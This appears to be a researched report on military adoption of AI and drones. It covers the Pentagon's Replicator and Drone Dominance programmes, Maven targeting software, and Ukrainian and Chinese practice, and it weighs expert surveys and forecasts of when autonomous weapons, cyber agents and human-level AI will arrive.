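Replicator's supporters told The Washington Times that it achieved a more important aim, changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. Its successors offer some evidence for this. The largest, Drone Dominance, tests drones in competitions called "gauntlets" and then orders from the winners. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan to start with 30,000 drones at $5,000 each and end with an order for 150,000 at $2,300 each.

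According to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon had ordered about 30,000 drones by September 2026 and planned to buy another 60,000. Together, these are less than half of the 200,000 it wants by 2027. The drones seem to be improving. Only 24% of those in the program's first competition flew ten kilometres, whereas all 11 that operators tested at long distance in the second reached 15. The two groups may not be comparable, since the second competition had a separate category for long-range attack.

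The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program could deliver as many drones as Replicator promised, but without the autonomy. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone that still needs a pilot won the program's first competition. Steckler thinks the Pentagon may end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

In November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* lists more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, which made up about 95% of the total, along with about 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 uncrewed vessels. Still, 1,300 attack drones for one command is probably more than Replicator delivered altogether. The American military had formed its first squadron of such drones, equipped with LUCAS, only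 in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

The Pentagon has reorganised its drone offices repeatedly. In August 2025, a task force took over Replicator's second phase, which dealt with defence against small drones. The rest of Replicator went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). In July 2026, a new office for unmanned systems brought together the task force, DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports that the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for DAWG in 2027, up from $225.9 million. The real increase is smaller, because the request combines the department's spending on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the money.

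Hegseth announced the most ambitious change in September 2026, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy and use drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the command to exist by October 2027, which requires legislation from Congress. He is also introducing new career paths for troops who specialise in autonomous systems. Replicator had neither its own command nor its own career paths.

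### Ukraine and China

Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side doesn't worry about sending faulty drones to the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works because most of the drones cost less than $1,000 and a unit can quickly get a different model, but it would be a reckless way to buy fighter jets.

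Drones also cost less to make in Ukraine. A Kyiv drone company pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of a typical American manufacturing wage. One manufacturer claims that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of limits on Chinese parts. The gap appears much smaller at the Pentagon's planned prices. Its attack drones would cost $5,000 at first and $2,300 later, compared with $1,000 for a Ukrainian drone, though the models may not be equivalent.

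Preparing drone pilots now takes longer than preparing the drones. Ukrainian soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, roughly six times as long as the fastest drone approval. The US Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, so its graduates presumably still have a lot to learn. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. It has not adopted fully autonomous drones at scale, because pilots still outperform them.

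The invasion sped up the adoption of some weapons more than others. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, but the first ones arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Some of Ukraine's top leaders also initially dismissed cheap FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, as too low-tech. They changed their minds when troops at the front demanded them.

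Much less is known about China. Its companies supply over 80% of the world's commercial drones, and China is on course to control the market for the older chips that drones use for flight control and communications. According to Steckler, the Chinese army reportedly trains soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in the enemy's algorithms. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Chinese experiments with decision support systems. This shows that China has the factories and the interest, but not how many of its units have autonomous drones or could use them well.

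China's factories would matter most in a long war, because urgency does less to fix a shortage of parts than to remove any other barrier. But China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they can't learn which drones fail under fire the way Ukrainian units do every week. Officers in any peacetime army can also be tempted to report that a favoured programme works, as the Apache units did.

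### Decision support outside targeting

Software avoids several of these obstacles because nobody has to manufacture each copy. Steckler judges that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than drones, although they still face technical limits, habit and the difficulty of fitting into existing units. The 18th Airborne Corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but within two years Maven was central to the corps's targeting. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences. That was fast for the Pentagon, but it still came nine years after Project Maven began.

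Steckler accepts that the spread of AI software greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran, but he argues that it neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. He likens counting the targets struck to counting the bombs dropped on Vietnam, a famously poor measure of progress. The White House, by contrast, declared the Iranian threat crushed. Even if Steckler is right, the strategy may have been at fault rather than the software, since hitting targets faster won't bring success if hitting them doesn't achieve the goal.

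Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider what it would take to use decision support for other staff work, and one of their two cases is ammunition. If Maven helps artillery find targets faster, the guns will also run out of shells sooner. Staff have to forecast how much each unit will need, find out how much it has left, order more, and plan a safe delivery route. Maven already has the target lists needed for a forecast. But units' reports of their remaining ammunition are known to be incomplete and inaccurate, and better software can't make up for the missing data.

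The other case is the schedule for air strikes, which takes 72 hours to prepare. It has taken that long since the Vietnam War, and the delay frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

| Stage | Hours before the day of flying | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | 72 to 60 | Not part of the proposal |
| Choosing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | Replace separate spreadsheets with one shared list |
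| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48 to 18 | Schedule flights much as parcel companies schedule deliveries; experts would still choose the weapons |
| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Produce the documents almost automatically |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that software could speed up steps that total 60 hours in the 72-hour cycle. But two of those steps overlap by 12 hours, so together the steps occupy only 48 hours of the cycle. If software did them instantly, the cycle would shrink to 24 hours, with 12 to set objectives and 12 between the orders and the first flights. Shortening it further would require changing how commanders set objectives or how squadrons prepare.

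Getting access to data will probably be harder than writing the software. Individual units keep much of the information in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets, and different headquarters often work from different versions. If one headquarters misses an update, it may plan a strike on a place that another has already moved to the no-strike list. The school in Minab was missing from the main targeting database for a similar reason.

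The tools in both cases are proposals, so the expected savings are based on comparisons with Maven and companies such as FedEx. A parcel company, however, knows where its vans are and does not operate under enemy fire. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may cut staff and review time too far, and that officers may check information less.

### Two theories of adoption

Steckler draws on two political scientists to explain why inventing a technology first is often not enough. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also co-wrote the experiments on identifying aircraft, developed adoption-capacity theory. Steckler summarises it as the claim that the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use the technology at scale. Jeffrey Ding argues that a state's ability to spread a technology, not just invent it, determines whether the state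 gains a transformative military advantage.

Horowitz's theory fits these cases fairly well. Maven spread quickly because it left the steps of targeting largely as they were. LUCAS was cheap and got its own squadron, while Replicator's drones went to units that had received no guidance on them. But the theory can fit any case if people judge how much reorganisation a technology needed after they know whether it was adopted. To test it fairly, researchers would rate several technologies on this in advance and then see which ones units use.

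The new American programmes could produce evidence against the theory in two ways. Units might learn to fight well with hundreds of thousands of drones before the Pentagon changes its training, doctrine or commands. Or the Pentagon might pay for the drones and complete the reorganisation but still be unable to get enough motors and batteries. The main obstacle would then be industrial, and neither money nor organisation would explain the delay.

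Ding's argument would be seriously weakened if a state gained a decisive advantage from a technology that only a few of its people used. Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for it, since the United States had only a handful in 1945. AI for breaking into computer networks could be another. A few dozen specialists could run it, and if they could reliably switch off an enemy's air defences, it would hardly matter how slowly the rest of the force adopted AI.

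## Expert assessments of which capabilities arrive first

Theories of adoption help explain why armed forces take up some technologies faster than others, but not when particular weapons will arrive. Researchers who want dates, or at least an order of arrival, have asked experts. But many of the experts' answers address slightly different questions, such as where AI would help most or how much autonomy a drone will have in 20 years.

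### What 111 practitioners find useful

The most relevant recent survey is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST invited 350 people, and 111 answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They include retired generals, former White House staff, diplomats and academics. Of the 111, 87% work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

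When IST asked where AI offered the armed forces the most opportunity, 73% of respondents chose cyber defence and 61% chose intelligence analysis. Respondents also chose decision support, logistics and research, and only 2% saw no significant opportunity.

These figures rank capabilities by usefulness, so they are only indirect evidence of when each will arrive. An officer might choose cyber defence because an attack on her network would be disastrous, because present defences are poor, or because she expects good software soon. Only the last reason concerns timing. The survey's answers on cybersecurity illustrate the difference. Cyber defence was the whole panel's favourite opportunity, but 57% of the 42 people who answered the optional chapter on cybersecurity expected AI to tilt the balance towards attackers.

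The ranking of risks also doesn't show when practitioners expect each danger, since someone can worry about a danger whether she expects it in 2027 or in 2050. Decisions speeding up beyond what human commanders can handle ranked first, and 62% placed it among their top three concerns. Weapons that kill without human authorisation ranked second. The ranking does show that practitioners take the argument about speed seriously.

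IST also asked which uses of AI respondents would rule out to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could lead to war between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| AI may not escalate an operation autonomously | 65% |
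| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The 56% is lower than the nuclear figures but notable, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to authorise each attack. A small majority of a group drawn mostly from the US government may want a stricter rule than their government has. That depends on what they meant by authorisation, since a commander who sends out a searching drone could be said to have authorised its attacks. The other 44% did not necessarily favour weapons that attack without authorisation. They did not select this item from a list, and some may have thought that existing rules were enough. On a separate question, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed.

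The sample limits how far these results generalise. IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already worry about AI are probably overrepresented. Any resulting bias would probably raise support for red lines more than it would change the ranking of cyber defence over logistics. Every respondent was based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, supported the survey as a partner, though nothing suggests that it changed the results. IST also showed everyone the options in the same order, which can favour the ones near the top. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and a random sample of 42 about 15.

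In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili points out that the survey opened just after the release of Claude Mythos and closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Respondents might have judged autonomous cyber operations differently a month later.

### The survey's questions about time

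A few of IST's more than 70 questions do mention time.

| Subject | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What AI agents can already do in cyber operations | Cyber chapter, 42 people | 92% said they can find software vulnerabilities on their own; 82% said they match experts on specific tasks |
| Cyber defences that AI will improve within five years | Cyber chapter, 42 people | 81% said all of them |
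| When AI raises the risk of biological weapons | Chemical and biological chapter, 25 people | 33% said it already does; 37% said within two to three years |
| When combining AI and robotics will pay off | General part of the survey | 57% said within ten years |
| When human-level AI will emerge | General part of the survey | Median of 2032 |

This table does not establish that cyber operations will come first, then biology, then robots. Different people answered the different chapters, and the question set the five-year limit, so a respondent who expected better defences next month would have given the same answer as one who expected them in four years. The 57% for robotics likewise includes anyone who expected the benefits much sooner than ten years. The answers about AI agents are the most useful because they concern the present, but they describe what the software can do, which is closer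 to "demonstrated" than to "fielded".

For human-level AI, IST asked respondents for the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median year for a 50% chance was 2032, and 80% of respondents gave 2035 or earlier. For AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, the median was 2038, although 20 respondents thought this would never happen.

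About one respondent in six had trouble with the question, evidently because they were not used to giving forecasts in this form. Two entered their three years in reverse, and another 17 gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% chance by 2035 but a 50% chance by 2030. The researchers kept only the middle estimate from each of those 17, which is a reasonable repair.

Other forecasters expect human-level AI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) at 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outdo a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but IST's "all domains" doesn't sound easier to meet, so differences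 in definition don't obviously explain a gap of 18 years. On a narrower question, the institute's experts expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the superforecasters said 2028.

Neither date refers to a military capability. A program that matched people at everything might need a data centre to run, in which case a planning staff could use it long before anyone could put it in a small drone. Armed forces would also have to buy it, test it and train people to use it. IST's respondents named staff expertise, data and slow purchasing, rather than the technology, as the main obstacles.

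### Cyber operations first, swarms much later

Paul Scharre comes closest to ranking capabilities by when they will arrive. In his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he expects cyber warfare to adopt AI fastest because AI already operates in computer networks, where attacks move at machine speed, while logistics slow physical warfare. He expects networked swarms on land, at sea and in the air over "the next several decades".

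In between, he imagines machine control spreading from today's automatic missile defences until it covers a whole front. On this account, software first takes over the decisions that leave the least time to react, then the slower ones.

Scharre's long dates for swarms are hard to reconcile with IST's dates, which have AI matching people at everything by 2032 and far surpassing them by 2038, unless something other than intelligence holds swarms back. Scharre thinks military culture matters too. He told Rodriguez that armed forces tend to be conservative because they never really know what works until they fight a war, and he compared today's officers with cavalrymen who had little enthusiasm for tanks. A peacetime army could therefore own excellent swarm software for years without reorganising around it. A long war between major powers would probably shorten his dates considerably.

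Scharre's forecast about cyber operations is still hard to check because it was about adoption, and governments keep most of their military hacking secret. The trials on AISI's simulated networks show that AI's ability to attack has grown quickly since the interview, but outsiders may not learn which cyber units use AI agents until years after this has become routine.

In a video discussion released in November 2025, Breaking Defense asked two other analysts, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS and Joshua Wallin of CNAS, what to expect by 2030. Breaking Defense's summary of expert opinion is that the biggest breakthroughs may come from software for logistics, intelligence and decisions rather than from "killer robots". This is a claim about importance, but it also implies an order, since a weapon that units don't yet have can't be a breakthrough by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly distinguishes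 targeting software, which already speeds up American operations, from physical autonomous systems, where it doubts that a transformation is near.

In all of these assessments, software arrives before machines that move. The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests, because Scharre and Wallin work at the same think tank, and everyone quoted here works at an American institution and follows the same public programmes. Chinese or Ukrainian officers might well give a different order.

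### A study of 2030 to 2040

In 2022, the head of the US Army's Futures Command asked which ways of combining people and machines would be feasible, useful and ethically acceptable by 2040. Five students at the Army War College spent about six months on an answer. The resulting report, *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023), defines each probability word as a range, so that "likely" means 56–70% and "highly likely" means 71–85%. This is useful because readers can otherwise take "likely" to mean almost anything above even odds.

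The study lists supply and maintenance among the likeliest "quick wins" for AI and autonomous systems. According to its forecasts, people are highly likely to remain in the loop through 2030. By 2040, the study forecasts that command systems will work mostly with people on the loop, and that artillery and missile units will use munitions that rank and attack targets by themselves. It forecasts that software agents that defend networks from small devices in the field will arrive between 2035 and 2040. It also forecasts that hardware will limit advanced AI weapons until 2040, which is consistent with the difficulty of putting a capable computer on a cheap drone.

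The students describe themselves as non-experts and give their overall estimate moderate confidence. They interviewed specialists and drew heavily on published articles, including company forecasts about 6G networks and new chips. Some dates are also imprecise. In one heading, the students predict that combined AI systems will likely approach human-level AI by 2040, but in the summary under it they predict this within five years, which would be 2028.

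A recent policy change could affect the expectation about people in the loop. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The War College study based its forecast mainly on concerns about ethics and bias, so it assumed American policy would stay cautious. A looser directive could bring American autonomous weapons into service earlier, even without technical advances.

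### Eight experts on drone missions

An older study, *United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Sigala, 2019), covers particular missions in more detail. Alberto Sigala, a US Air Force captain, wrote it as a master's thesis. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This keeps a senior officer from swaying the other experts. Over two rounds, a panel of three drone pilots, three people who buy or test drones, and two professors listed missions and rated how autonomous each would be in 20 years, or about 2039.

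On the scale, 1 meant no autonomy, 2 a person in the loop, 3 shared control, 4 a person on the loop, and 5 full autonomy.

| Mission | Panel's average or range for about 2039 |
|---|---|
| Surveillance and reconnaissance | Above 4.0, up from 2.4 in 2019 |
| Refuelling in the air | 3.9 |
| Decoy or wingman for a crewed fighter | 3.9 |
| All strike missions together | 3.6 |
| Close air support | Lowest of the strike missions |
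| Cargo and supply | Pilots mostly 1 or 2; the others 4 or 5 |

Sigala asked panellists about levels of autonomy at a fixed date, not when capabilities would arrive. The ratings indicate an order of arrival only if every mission develops at a similar pace. Panellists estimated how long particular obstacles would take to overcome, but none gave a year for an autonomous wingman. With eight panellists, changing one answer by a single step moves an average by about 0.13, so small differences between missions mean little.

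The experts' reasons are more informative than the averages. Close air support means attacking enemies near friendly troops, and one of the professors doubted that soldiers would trust an automated system to fire so close to them. That distrust could delay the capability even if the software works, and better cameras would reduce it only slowly.

Sigala's panel disagreed most sharply about cargo delivery, the War College's "quick win," and this split is harder to explain. Delivering supplies involves no decision to kill, and the buyers and professors expected it to need little human control. Yet the pilots gave it about the lowest ratings of any mission. Perhaps they knew more about landing a loaded aircraft at a rough site under fire. But they also rated nearly every mission lower than the others did, so they may have been more attached to having a pilot.

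### A date for fully autonomous weapons

Users of Metaculus (2025) have estimated when the first G-20 country will field lethal AI weapons that work with no human in the loop. In August 2025, their median estimate was May 2031. They gave a 25% chance that it would happen before late April 2029, 25% that it would happen after July 2037, and 7.4% that it would happen after January 2050. Only 17 people had taken part, so a few more could have moved the median considerably.

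The question is about when such weapons will be fielded, which is clearer than when they will "exist", but the answer still depends on how its other words are read. A ship's automatic gun needs no one to approve each shot, so a literal reader could say that several G-20 countries fielded such a weapon decades ago. A reader who requires learning software and no human supervision would exclude it. Ukraine is not in the G-20, so even routine use of its pilotless drones would not count. Russia is a member, and its Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia look more like an experiment so far, but they might qualify if ordinary units receive them with software that picks the target.

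This forecast doesn't contradict Scharre's estimate of several decades. One country could issue one type of such weapon to a few units in 2031 while large swarms on both sides of a front were still far off.

In another recent poll, run by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts how frontier AI and the rules around it would affect the world order by 2035. The answers, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, concern which states gain power rather than which weapons they get first.

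### How earlier forecasts have done

According to ChinaTalk's *War in Taiwan*, Brookings Institution defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon tried to predict in his 2000 book, *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*, which of a few dozen emerging technologies would succeed by 2020 and which would fail. He later graded his own predictions in a retrospective (Brookings, 2018).

O'Hanlon correctly expected computers to improve enormously, but he did not adequately foresee the new vulnerabilities they would create in cyberspace. He later thought these might be the most consequential development of the whole period. His forecast was good on the technology but poor on its effect on war. People tend to judge their own forecasts leniently, so his admission of such a large miss is fairly credible.

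A list of promising technologies makes this kind of mistake easy because it focuses on what each invention will do for its owner. The list included computers as an advantage but omitted the weakness they created. IST's question about opportunities could mislead in the same way. An army that gives AI to every headquarters also gives its enemies a new target to corrupt or deceive, and asking where AI would be most useful won't reveal when enemies will gain that ability.

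O'Hanlon (2018) made another forecast in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, where he argues that budget decisions need category-by-category analysis rather than general excitement about the future. About 14 years of the forecast period remain.

The War College study is only three years old, but events already allow a provisional score.

| Forecast made in 2023 | Record by late 2026 | Score so far |
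|---|---|---|
| Supply and maintenance among the likeliest quick wins | Targeting software spread through American commands first; using Maven-style tools for ammunition planning is still a proposal | Behind |
| People stay in the loop through 2030 | Officers approved the strikes in Gaza and Iran; a few drones in Ukraine reportedly chose their own targets | Mostly holding |
| Agents defending networks from small devices, 2035–2040 | Models already find real software faults and take over simulated networks | Perhaps too late |
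| Munitions that rank and attack targets themselves by 2040 | Terminal guidance is routine; target selection is in reported tests | On course |

The first row shows targeting arriving before staff work on supplies. Supplies look like an easier place to start, since a mistake there wastes shells instead of killing civilians, but money and data seem to have mattered more than the danger of a mistake. The Pentagon had been paying for targeting software since 2017, and targeting staff had better data than supply staff. The Breaking Defense discussion also mentions logistics alongside intelligence and decisions, and on this record logistics will probably be the slowest of the three.

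The third row is less certain because defending a vehicle's computer in the field, with no connection, is a different task from breaking into a simulated company network from a data centre. The software may be ready ten years early, but vehicles may not get it until the expected date.

### What a forecast of order would need

None of these studies had the same experts estimate when each military capability on a shared list would be demonstrated, fielded and used at scale. To do so, a researcher would define those three stages for each capability, shuffle the list for every respondent, and ask for a range of years.

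The ranges matter because medians alone can make the order of arrival look more certain than it is. Suppose an expert gives a median of 2030 for AI agents in cyber units and 2033 for autonomous wingmen, with a standard deviation of four years for each. If the two dates are independent and normally distributed, the difference has a mean of three years and a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 years. The chance that the cyber agents come first is only about 70%. It would be higher if the dates were correlated because the same things, such as slow progress in AI generally, delayed both. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 77%.

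The table collects the forecasts with the stage that each seems to mean. Scharre's are from his interview with Rodriguez.

| Capability | Expected order or date | Source | Stage meant | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that find software vulnerabilities alone | Already here | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, cyber chapter | Demonstrated | None among these sources |
| AI in cyber warfare | Fastest adoption | Scharre, in Rodriguez | Used at scale | Little public evidence either way |
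| Software for intelligence and decisions | Ahead of "killer robots", by 2030 | Breaking Defense | Used at scale | None; targeting software is already there |
| Supply and maintenance | Quick win | Adams and colleagues | Fielded | Pilots in Sigala expected little autonomy in cargo flights |
| Cyber-defence agents on small devices | 2035–2040 | Adams and colleagues | Fielded | IST's cyber group expected better defences within five years, though not on this hardware |
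| Lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop | Median of May 2031 | Metaculus | Fielded by one G-20 country | Depends on whether older automatic weapons count |
| Munitions that rank and attack targets | By 2040 | Adams and colleagues | Fielded | Possibly later than Metaculus, depending on the weapon |
| Drone wingmen supervised by a person | About 2039 | Sigala | Unclear | Pilots expected less autonomy than the others |
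| Close air support by drones | Least autonomous strike mission in about 2039 | Sigala | Unclear | One panellist doubted that drones would do it at all |
| Large cooperative swarms | Several decades | Scharre, in Rodriguez | Used at scale | Hard to square with human-level AI by 2032 |
| Human-level AI | 2032 or 2050 | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues; Forecasting Research Institute | Demonstrated | 18 years between the two medians |
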